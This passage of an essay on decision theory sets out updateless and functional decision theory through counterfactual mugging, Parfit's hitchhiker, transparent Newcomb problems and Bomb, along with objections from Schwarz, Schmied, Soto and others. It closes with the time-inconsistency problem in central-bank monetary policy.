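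V(a) = Σ P(s | o) × u(a, s).

The second sum leaves out every outcome that o has ruled out, while the first keeps them all. Decision theorists call the first method *updateless*, since "updating" means revising probabilities in light of evidence. An updateless agent still responds to what she observes, because her policy may prescribe different acts for different observations, but she doesn't use those observations to judge which policy is best.

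### Paying for a coin that fell the wrong way

The two methods disagree in *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in which FAWS describes feeling committed to pay. A very reliable predictor of people's choices tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and he is asking for the money.

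If we treat the predictor as infallible, her two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before she knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Given the chance, she would gladly have committed to paying before she learned the result. Now that she knows it was tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, but an updateless agent still pays. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no good effects, and so does EDT, because paying is not evidence of anything good that she doesn't already know about.

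Resolute choice doesn't cover this case, because somebody who first hears of the game when the predictor asks for her money has no plan to carry out.

One participant in the 2010 thread under Armstrong's post asked whether it matters if the coin fell a thousand years ago. It makes no difference to the first formula, even though the agent had not been born and so could not have committed herself before the toss. Until the predictor told her the result, she knew no more about how an ancient coin had landed than about a newly tossed one, so each side still gets a probability of one half. She judges the policy from a standpoint before she *learned* the result, which doesn't have to be before the toss.

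A causal decision theorist who wanted to make a real commitment would care instead about when the forecast was made, as he does in Newcomb's problem. Binding himself last week to pay would have gained him an average of $4,950 if the predictor made the forecast yesterday, but would have cost him an average of $50 if the forecast was made when the coin was tossed.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

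The rule applies when the agent has lost the toss, as in counterfactual mugging, and also when she already has what she wanted. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case from Parfit in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city, but only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether people are lying. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

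Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying gets her nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. If she knows in the desert that she will reason this way, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Suppose the driver misjudges honest people as often as liars.

| Policy | Driver judges her correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges her (1%) | Value |
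|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Don't pay | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

The *transparent Newcomb problem* replaces the opaque box with a second transparent one. The predictor puts the million in it only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. She sees that both are full, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, as they did for the agent who looked inside the opaque box.

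MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate each policy's expected winnings when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent who would take both boxes if both were full usually finds the second one empty, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 if both were full usually finds the million. If the predictor is wrong and the second box is empty, she can take the $1,000, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Her expected winnings are the same even if she did not know the game was coming, as long as she then acts as she would have wanted to commit to act.

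The better policy is ahead by $979,010 in both problems because, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, they have the same structure. In each, somebody gives a benefit worth $1 million to an agent they expect to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, or that cheating a rescuer seems immoral in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't. The problems also differ in timing. If the hitchhiker meant it when she told the driver she would pay, she made a decision in the desert that Gauthier or McClennen could ask her to honour. The agent facing the boxes may not have made any earlier decision.

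The transparent problem has to specify exactly what the predictor forecasts. If he simply forecast whether she would take one box, she could adopt the policy of taking both boxes when the million is there and one when it is missing, which would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this paradox by having the predictor forecast her response to one particular observation. That response is part of her policy, which cannot depend on what he puts in the box.

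### Two ideas that often go together

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, includes updateless choice but adds a claim about what an agent decides. They treat her decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and outputs an act. A twin who reasons exactly as she does computes the same function, and so, in effect, does a predictor with an accurate model of her. Her choice therefore settles the function's output wherever the function is computed.

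They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. The sum doesn't change from one week to the next, and they write that the agent's decision function likewise cannot give different outputs today and tomorrow *on the same input*. A competent forecast made yesterday therefore can't differ from what she does today.

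This is a more careful claim than that strategies have no date. The Countess's memories are part of the input, so FDT, like her lifelong strategy, allows that she would have paid on Monday and will refuse on Wednesday. It requires only that anyone who correctly forecasts Wednesday's answer has worked it out from Wednesday's input.

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ideas by pairing each of three ways of evaluating a choice (evidential, causal and functional) once with updateless choice and once with ordinary, "updateful" choice.

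| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent problem, agents who follow any updateless theory take one box and agents who follow any updateful theory take both, so FDT's claim about shared functions makes no difference there. The claim does make a difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where being updateless doesn't help because neither twin has seen anything she could disregard. A causal decision theorist who selects a policy still regards her twin's policy as beyond her influence, so she defects.

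The two ideas therefore remove different deadlines for committing. Updateless choice removes the need to commit before learning the relevant facts. The EDT agent of the previous section had to bind herself before somebody opened the box at noon, but an updateless agent can look first and still act on the policy that was best at 11:00. FDT's further claim removes the need to commit before somebody scans or copies the agent. The program that missed its chance to rewrite itself before being copied would still cooperate with its copy if it followed FDT.

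Updateless CDT makes it unnecessary to commit separately for each occasion, but the second deadline still applies to when the agent became updateless. The theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the causal diagram has an arrow from the agent's policy to the forecast, as MacDermott and colleagues draw it. That arrow is right only if the policy was in place when the predictor made the forecast. Suppose instead that the predictor scanned an agent at 6:00 and she adopted updateless CDT at 7:00. Her new policy did not cause his forecast. Both came from her original code, just as twins' policies come from the code they share. So she takes both boxes, for the same reason that she would defect against a twin.

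EDT never had the second deadline, so an updateless version of it removes both deadlines without FDT's claim about functions. This is an advantage, because the claim is hard to make precise. To compare her options, an FDT agent has to imagine her decision function giving an output it does not give, which is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false. MacDermott and colleagues think the difficulty is deeper, because experiments can establish what causes what, but nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends on the output of her decision function. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute.

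### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes functional decision theory (FDT) using several examples. In one, a person has done something that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that she will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, because she is already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

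Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay $1 do far better than those who refuse. Among people who see a full second box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. That comparison is sensible for an engineer designing an agent, but even the engineer might not choose FDT, since somebody could punish agents for following it. It might be better to build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would rather be ruined than give in.

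One reader objected that Schwarz's unlucky agents can't exist, because a blackmailer who never makes mistakes never threatens anybody who would refuse. Schwarz replied that he had meant all his predictors to be fallible, so the situations are rare but possible. He also granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He doesn't think this average is the right test of a theory of rational choice, but admits that he can't prove it isn't.

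Another defender suggested that the person who receives the threat might be only a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering, and that she very probably is one if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. The suggestion resembles the argument that an agent may be a simulation, but it requires a stronger assumption, because a hypothetical person, unlike a simulation, does not exist.

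Schwarz's strangest example concerns a much earlier decision. A man is wondering whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so he follows FDT, has children and is miserable. Someone objected that the grandfather must then have faced the same choice, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

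The father-and-son example requires both ideas in FDT. The son has to set aside his knowledge that he exists, and he has to treat his own reasoning as determining what his father did decades ago. An updateless CDT agent would also set aside that knowledge, but he would not think his choice could affect his father's, so he would remain childless. The blackmail example requires only the first idea. An updateless agent of any of the three kinds would refuse to pay the $1, provided that the blackmailer's forecast depended on the agent's policy.

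### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the best-known counterexample, called Bomb. Elias Schmied gives a simplified version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post online by early July 2026. The last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, it will cover her living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected her to choose the right-hand box on seeing it. Otherwise he would have left the left-hand box empty. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

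FDT recommends the left-hand box. Suppose she considers burning to death a trillion times worse than cleaning up the glitter. If her policy is to choose left even when she sees a bomb, she has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, which is as bad in expectation as a trillionth of a cleaning. She will almost certainly have to clean up the glitter if her policy is to choose right. The first policy is therefore far better before she looks, but she has now looked and seen a bomb in the box.

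As defenders point out, people with the first policy almost never see a bomb, which makes it a good policy to have. But it doesn't help the woman who does see one. A reader in the LessWrong thread on Schmied's post thought the best case for choosing left was that she should assume she is a simulation and can spare the real woman from facing the bomb. MacAskill's original predictor used a simulation, but Schmied leaves it out as unnecessary. If the predictor worked some other way, there would be no simulation and she would have to be the real woman.

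Another reader denied that FDT agents try to change the past. On this view, her decision *determines* the past by ensuring that a world where she sees the bomb and chooses left always had negligible weight compared with the alternatives. Schmied replied that this amounts to saying that what she sees is almost certainly not real, a metaphysical claim that needs defending as one. It is hard to see how she could rely on that claim with the bomb in front of her.

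A third reader proposed that people who find FDT attractive should choose the right-hand box whichever decision theory they think most likely, because nobody can be certain enough of such a theory to stake their life on it against such odds. This is good advice under uncertainty, but it doesn't help establish whether the left-hand box would be the rational choice for somebody who was sure of FDT.

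### A commitment that nobody made

One objection to all these examples is that a commitment never made cannot bind anyone. Suppose a friend says: "I tossed a coin last night. If you had been here, I would have offered you a hundred to one on heads, and you would have accepted. It was tails, so you owe me $100." The friend may be right about what would have happened, but you owe nothing because you never made the bet.

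Defenders of updateless choice can answer that the friend would not have paid on heads either. The predictor in counterfactual mugging would have paid the agent $10,000 on heads, provided she pays when he asks for $100 on tails, so her policy of paying is worth $4,950, whereas paying friends for imaginary bets is worth nothing. Defenders can add that the imagined commitment is a way of finding the best policy, and that the agent should follow that policy because it is best, not because the commitment obliges her to.

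The answer rebuts the comparison with the friend but not the complaint, because after tails the $10,000 is the only reason to pay, and the agent knows she will never get it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Real precommitments take foresight and often money, and it would be odd if a rational agent needed them to act well. But Parfit's householder had good reason to take a drug that made him do mad things, and that did not make the mad things rational. Someone who agrees with Parfit can accept all the figures for the value of policies and still deny that a good policy makes the act it requires a good one.

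Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the boxes, whereas an agent who acts as she would have committed to act need not avoid free information, because it never leads her away from her best policy. This is a real advantage, and it doesn't depend on any idea of keeping one's word. Critics can reply that the blindfold is just another useful precaution, like the householder's drug.

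The two sides disagree about whether outcomes that an agent knows did not happen can still count when she chooses. If they can, she needs no past decision. Dora, who only imagined that she had decided to drink the toxin, would then have the same reason to drink as Clara if drinking was the best policy given what they both believe. If such outcomes can't count, only something that actually happened could give the agent a reason to pay, and in counterfactual mugging no such event occurred. Updateless choice can therefore do without a date of adoption only if they can count, and its defenders then cannot also appeal to people's respect for commitments they really made.

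### The "great commitment"

Schmied suggests keeping FDT's recommendations and giving up the claim that they are rational. He invites people to make, on the spot, the general precommitment that Armstrong's readers had discussed in 2010, which he calls the *great commitment*. Decision theory would still be about which choices are rational. A separate subject, commitment theory, would work out what the great commitment requires, even where keeping it is irrational. Schmied compares it to being loyal to one's past self, and believes that people can make it, much as a person can get herself out of bed by having decided the night before to rise early. (He doesn't prefer this framing himself. He thinks that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions, but that it may win over people who find FDT absurd.)

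The proposal answers the objection that the commitments are imaginary by having people make a real one, but that commitment is again made at a particular time. Schmied asks his readers to commit on a count of three. His hitchhiker, standing at the cash machine, is relieved that she made the great commitment *before* going into the desert, and says that before making it she would not have paid. One LessWrong reader complained that there was no warning. Part of this reader's mind had started trying to commit while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to commit without thinking it through.

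Giving the commitment a date also makes it harder to maintain Schmied's claim that making it is good by definition. Suppose a predictor tells a woman on Monday that his coin landed tails, and gives her until Wednesday to pay the $100. On Tuesday she reads Schmied's post. She could commit to acting on the best earlier policy in every case, including Monday's, or only in cases that arise from Tuesday onwards. The second commitment would serve her just as well in future and save her $100 now, so she should prefer it unless somebody will later judge her by how she treats Monday's predictor. Schmied's reason for making a general precommitment, that it leads to better outcomes, therefore doesn't support including Monday's case. Son-of-CDT similarly makes an exception for predictors who scanned its predecessor too early.

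Schmied answers the charge that his readers would become versions of Son-of-CDT by saying that human beings hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough. A predictor would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the great commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and Schmied finds it hard to imagine one that could, because the two people are so alike.

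A forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to matter. With the usual sums in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right just over half the time, and parents and old friends often do better than that. But Schmied needs only the narrower point that their forecasts don't depend on whether a later commitment covers them. Suppose the Countess's old friend tells the Baron on Sunday that she will never pay, and on Tuesday she makes the great commitment. The friend based his forecast on her pride, and he would surely have said the same whether her commitment was going to include earlier forecasts or exempt them. If so, she loses nothing on account of Sunday's forecast by choosing either version. Predictors who can foresee a person's future philosophy in that much detail may be possible, but there is no sign that anybody has met one.

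The reply therefore supports the conclusion that people lose very little by making the great commitment instead of having followed FDT all along, but not that they lose little by making it late. If the friend had thought the Countess likely to pay, and the Baron had already threatened her by the time she committed herself on Thursday, her commitment could not have deterred him. That case involves only an ordinary judgement of what she was like at the time, not a precise forecast. Schmied himself urges readers to make the commitment as soon as possible, which would be odd advice if the date hardly mattered.

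A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei objected to giving up the word "rational". Wei would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational than accept one on which they force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that one could instead say rationality has two sides. This would make the proposal less provocative, but it would leave the woman facing the bomb with two answers and no way to choose between them.

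A possible exception to Schmied's claim about human beings also came up in the LessWrong thread. According to *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a person's choices are evidence of what similar agents far away in a very large universe will choose, which gives her a reason to cooperate with them. Schmied at first treated this as the one case where people face the problem of Son-of-CDT, but withdrew the exception after a reader persuaded him that ordinary evidential reasoning already recommends such cooperation. Another commenter replied that it could still matter how much the cooperating person disregards. If she disregarded nearly everything she has learned, she might have no particular reason to think that her own values are common across the universe, and might then give more weight to other values. Schmied agreed that this could change what such cooperation requires. A commitment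 that covers only what she learns after making it would leave in place her present beliefs about how common her values are.

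## Which earlier standpoint the policy is judged from

Someone who acts as she would have committed to act need not have committed on any particular day. She does need probabilities for comparing policies, however, and people's probabilities change as they learn things. In counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 after tails and would have paid $10,000 on heads, let p be the chance of heads. A policy of paying is then worth

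p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100,

which is positive only if p is above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent.

Suppose the coin lands on Monday. On Tuesday a friend who saw it land tells the agent that it was tails, and this friend is right about such things 99.5 per cent of the time. On Wednesday the predictor confirms this and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid her only if he expected her to hand over the $100 in exactly these circumstances, including the friend's remark.

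| Standpoint | Chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the friend speaks | 50% | $4,950 |
| After the friend speaks, before the predictor does | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| After the predictor speaks | 0% | −$100 |

The first two standpoints both come before the predictor's announcement, but the first favours paying and the second favours refusing. An agent who knows only that she should judge from before the announcement therefore doesn't know whether to pay on Wednesday.

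Not all evidence causes this trouble. If the friend had instead told her that the coin was weighted to land heads once in 200 tosses, the first two standpoints would agree, provided that the predictor accounted for what she knew about the coin. Both before and after the remark, the best policy is to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is weighted this way. Standpoints disagree when her reward in one situation depends on what she would do in another. In the original case, if the coin had landed heads, the friend would almost certainly have said "heads", but the predictor would have rewarded her for what she would do after hearing "tails".

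### Before birth or after it

A causal decision theorist also has to specify where the standpoint falls in the causal order. Cooper and colleagues point this out in a note about a predictor who bases his forecast in Newcomb's problem on the agent's DNA at birth. If the agent imagines committing herself after her birth, the commitment comes too late to influence the forecast, so the best policy by CDT's standards is to take both boxes. If she imagines committing herself early enough before her birth to shape her DNA, the best policy is to take one.

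The commitment only has to be imaginary, so the fact that nobody can commit to anything before birth, or change her genes by doing so, is not an objection by itself. But CDT has no rule for how far back the imagined commitment can be placed. If it can be early enough to influence any forecast, the agent will take one box even when the forecast was made long before she existed, which largely abandons the idea that only the effects of her choice count. If it has to fall within her lifetime, she will take one box when the forecast is based on her school reports but two when it is based on her DNA.

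Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by judging policies evidentially, so they only need to specify what the agent knows at the chosen standpoint.

### Meacham's initial credences

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposes a rule that judges a policy from the standpoint the agent had when she first held beliefs. He introduces it in reply to a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more leaves her better off, so she takes them all and ends with −9.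 If she could bind herself at the outset to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues blamed her inability to bind herself, not the decision theory. Meacham answers that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so her success doesn't justify the advice given to an Eve who can't.

His *cohesive* decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks *comprehensive strategies*, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. With CS for the proposition that she follows a given strategy and w for a possible world, the value of the strategy is

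CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences (her first degrees of belief) and iu for her initial utilities. The colon can have either an evidential or a causal reading. Her present credences enter only as part of the decision problem to which the strategy assigns an act. Unlike Gauthier and McClennen, Meacham requires no earlier plan, and no willpower or foresight either.

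Some people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her present credences, not her initial ones. He replies that this assumes the theory in dispute if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. The reply is fair, but it does not explain why her first credences should have more authority than those she held on her tenth birthday. Meacham himself calls it arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last.

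It is also unclear whether people have any initial credences. A newborn has no view about whether coins are fair, and a child acquires such views gradually. A second version of Meacham's theory lets the agent use her present utilities and average over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been. This helps if she has forgotten her initial credences, but it doesn't help if she never had any.

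Even if an agent has a definite first moment, judging the policy from her initial credences doesn't help if they already include the information that the rule was supposed to set aside. Meacham describes a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in which the agent's initial credences already reflect what the boxes contain. If she has known from the start that the million is missing, she never expected to get rich by taking one box, so even an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would take both.

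Meacham therefore prefers to read ic as the subject's *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. These need not be credences that anyone has ever held. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* compares several accounts of them. One again identifies them with the subject's initial credences, and so has trouble with subjects who have evidence from the moment they come into existence. On David Lewis's account of evidence, for example, a woman who came into existence a minute ago with a full set of apparent memories would have had evidence immediately. Another identifies ur-priors with the subject's *evidential standards*, her standards for what to believe given any body of evidence.

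The second account handles the case of the woman with the apparent memories, but its standpoint is not earlier in any ordinary sense. She reaches it by separating her present state of mind into what she has learned and how she thinks evidence should be weighed. She needs no history to do this, though if her standards change next year, her best policy may change too. Bayesians also disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same ur-priors. If people may differ, two women who have learned the same things could face the same predictor, and one might be right to pay him and the other right to refuse.

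Another proposal, in Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), uses the probabilities of an "outsider" who exists in none of the possible worlds. Armstrong applies them to a version of Sleeping Beauty in which no woman exists at first. Experimenters toss a coin and create one woman on heads, or two identical women in separate rooms on tails. None of them could have committed herself before the toss. But Armstrong assumes that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same, so the women should decide as they would have if one woman had existed all along and could have committed them in advance. The outsider gives heads a probability of one half, which everyone accepts, and nobody has to settle what a newly created woman should believe about the coin.

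Judging the policy from an outsider's standpoint removes the need for an earlier self, but it works because everyone agrees about the coin. It doesn't help the agent whose friend saw the coin land, because the agent still has to decide whether the outsider has heard the friend's remark.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks the agent for $100. If it is even, he gives her $10,000, but only if he expected her to pay in the odd case. The digit turns out to be odd. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have come out differently, so it is doubtful that there was ever a standpoint from which the question was open.

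If a standpoint is just a state of information, there was an earlier standpoint from which to judge the policy. Before she looked the digit up, she had no more reason to expect an odd digit than an even one, and a bookmaker could have offered her sensible odds. At that point, a policy of paying was worth $4,950, as it was with the coin.

The answer is different with ur-priors. In the standard theory of probability, whatever is true in every possible world has probability 1, and an odd digit of pi is odd in all of them. Even without evidence, a perfect reasoner would have known that the digit is odd, given probability 0 to its being even, and valued a policy of paying at −$100. A defender of ur-priors who wants the agent to pay has to give the agent the beliefs of an imperfect reasoner and decide which calculations that reasoner has already done.

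It is hard to find a natural limit on how early the standpoint can be. If it is right to pay over the trillionth digit of pi, it may be right to pay over the hundredth, which a computer can produce instantly, or over the second decimal place, which most people learned at school. Somebody could even demand $100 because he would have paid $10,000 if two and two had made five. Nearly everyone would refuse him, but there may well have been a time when they could not add. An agent also cannot disregard all her calculations, since she has to calculate to find out which policy is best.

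One participant in a LessWrong discussion proposed that an agent should disregard what she has observed but not what she has calculated. Such an agent pays when the outcome depends on a coin and refuses when it depends on a digit, and she never has a reason to avoid thinking. The participant accepted that she would lose money to predictors who use digits, but expected few of them. The researcher Martín Soto, whose post had started the discussion, replied that philosophers since Quine have doubted that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. The participant was unconvinced, arguing that a designer can tell what comes in through an agent's sensors from what it works out internally. That seems right for many machines, but it would be strange if the agent's duty to pay depended on whether she had looked up a digit in a published table, which is an observation, or worked it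 out, which is a calculation.

### Soto's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto's post argues that updateless choice would solve fewer problems for highly intelligent agents than its supporters hoped. An updateless agent uses its *prior*, the probabilities it held before the information came in, to decide which information its later acts will depend on. Letting an act depend on information helps the agent adapt to its circumstances, but others who foresee the dependence may exploit it, as a blackmailer exploits somebody who pays whenever a threat is credible. According to Soto, no rule can identify the safe dependences for every prior, so the agent has to rely on its own prior, which may be poor.

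Suppose an agent believes that almost all strangers are swindlers, so it decides at the outset that nothing a stranger says will ever affect what it does. It loses nothing to swindlers, but it also drives on when a stranger shouts that the bridge ahead has collapsed, even though it believes the warning.

Soto argues that if the agent learned everything first and then chose what to act on, this choice would itself depend on everything it had learned, and other parties could exploit that dependence too. If the choice did not depend on what it had learned, the agent would be back to relying on its prior.

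In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to portraying updateless agents as afraid of information. He argued that such an agent responds to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody perversely punishes it for knowing things. Soto agreed and granted that the post had caricatured updateless agents in places, but he maintained that the earlier self may want the wrong response.

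Yudkowsky's claim, which he had also made with Soares, is correct if the policy is judged by the prior. Soto instead judges the policy by how it turns out in a world that the prior described badly. A defender can reply that an agent has to start from some beliefs, and a good prior allows for its own mistakes. Soto accepts that this helps, but points out that the allowance has to end somewhere, and expects it to end well before the agent knows enough to settle its policy permanently.

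### Revising the prior

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider priors that leave out a possibility. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare (keep going). One driver, the predictor, perfectly forecasts how the other, Alice, will respond to each of his moves, and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She adopts the policy of always daring, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever she is going to do.

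A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new thought and crashes. An *open-minded* one uses what she now understands to ask what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, then follows the policy that was best under that revised prior. If that probability is q, the two policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy when he dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value |
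|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | he swerves, 0 | they crash, −10 | −10q |
| Swerve | he dares, −1 | he dares, −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves if q is greater than one tenth. Macé and colleagues emphasise that revising a prior this way differs from ordinary learning, because Alice doesn't treat the other driver's decision to dare as evidence that he is crazy. If she decides that q should have been one in twenty, she keeps going, even though the other driver must be crazy, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. She then loses 10 for certain because of what a normal predictor would have done. Open-mindedness therefore corrects an omission from her prior but doesn't protect her from the usual losses of updateless choice.

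Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), describes an iterated counterfactual mugging that uses a single coin flip. Suppose the coin lands tails and the predictor returns every day to ask for another $100, but would have paid $10,000 on each visit had it landed heads. Judged from before the toss, every payment is part of a good policy, so an updateless agent keeps paying and has lost $5,000 after fifty days. If she then realizes for the first time that the coin might have tails on both sides, the method of Macé and colleagues lets her revise her prior. But she should stop paying only if she concludes that she should have been more than 98 per cent sure of this from the start.

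An open-minded Alice can also be exploited. If q is above one tenth, a normal predictor can dare on purpose, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 against him if she never revised her policy. Macé and colleagues prove that no policy can always be both best on the revised prior and safe from such tricks, and they prioritize being best on the revised prior. This seems right here, because an Alice who had always known about crazy predictors, and thought them that likely, would also have chosen to swerve, and the normal predictor would have exploited her in the same way.

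Alice would still face the problem if she reserved some probability from the start for the hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. A reply in the discussion of *open minded updatelessness* accepts that this would make rash commitments less likely. But once she has thought of crazy predictors, she has to choose whether to judge her policy by her old, vaguer prior or by a new one. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends such catch-all hypotheses and argues that orthodox Bayesian theory can treat new ideas as refinements of possibilities it already covers. If so, the two priors may have more in common than Macé and colleagues suppose, though Alice still needs a probability for crazy predictors in particular.

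Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose that figure. If she divides her belief equally between the two kinds of predictor, q is one half and she swerves. If she considers how rarely crazy predictors would have survived long enough to meet her, she may set q at one in fifty and keep going. Under another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, a new idea should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones, but this does not determine the new idea's probability. The revised prior is assigned to the time of her original decision, but she works it out with concepts and principles she did not have then.

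### Whether the date has gone

Macé and colleagues define "time 0" as the point from whose epistemic perspective the agent decides to become updateless. This date of adoption can affect what she does. Suppose two women each resolve to follow whatever policy is best by the probabilities she holds at the time. One resolves on Monday, before the friend has said anything about the coin, and the other on Tuesday night. When the predictor asks for $100 on Wednesday, the woman who resolved on Monday pays and the one who resolved on Tuesday refuses, although by then they know the same things.

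The difference disappears if both resolve to judge from a standpoint that doesn't depend on when they resolve, such as ur-priors that include neither the toss nor the friend's report. But the woman choosing a rule on Tuesday night has a financial reason not to choose that one, like the reader of Schmied's post who gained by exempting Monday's predictor. By her own estimate, setting aside what her friend said will cost her $49.50 on average, so she will normally adopt the rule only if she already thinks rationality requires it.

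The date of adoption therefore stops mattering only for those who accept one standpoint as correct for everybody, whatever they know when they adopt the rule. Ur-priors are the most promising candidate, but they give the wrong answer about digits of pi for anyone who thinks those should be treated like coin flips, and people who disagree about ur-priors will disagree about policies. For everyone else, the question is now when an agent fixed the probabilities she uses to judge a commitment, rather than when she made it. Under Michael Woodford's rule, a central bank judges policy from a standpoint in the distant past, which raises the same question of why the bank should go back further than today.

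## Central banks: commitment from today or from the distant past

A central bank that chose the commitment that looks best today would promise low inflation in the future but allow a little more now. Under the rule Woodford proposed in 1999, the bank instead follows the commitment it would have chosen in the distant past, which rules out the extra inflation. The two commitments differ mainly at the start, but economists have argued about that difference ever since.

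The argument begins with a problem that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott first identified, as Svensson and Woodford (2003) note in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*. Firms set their prices partly according to the inflation they expect. Before they form those expectations, the bank does best to plan for low inflation, because firms that expect it hold their prices down. Once they have formed them, a burst of inflation would raise output and could no longer affect those expectations. The original plan is then no longer the best option, even though the bank has learned nothing new and its goals are the same. Economists usually call this *time inconsistency*. The CDT agent who hired an assistant to threaten it and later paid to send him away has the same fault, if it is one.

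### The model and three rules

Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, sets out the standard model. In quarter t, πₜ is inflation and xₜ is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if all prices were flexible. The bank tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ βᵗ [πₜ² + λ(xₜ − x*)²].

Because the terms are squared, one large miss adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total. The weight λ measures how much the bank cares about output compared with inflation, and β, a number slightly below 1, discounts later quarters. The target x* is usually positive, since monopoly and other distortions keep output below the level that is best for society.

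The bank cannot have whatever inflation and output it likes. They are linked by the *Phillips curve*,

πₜ = κxₜ + βEₜπₜ₊₁ + uₜ,

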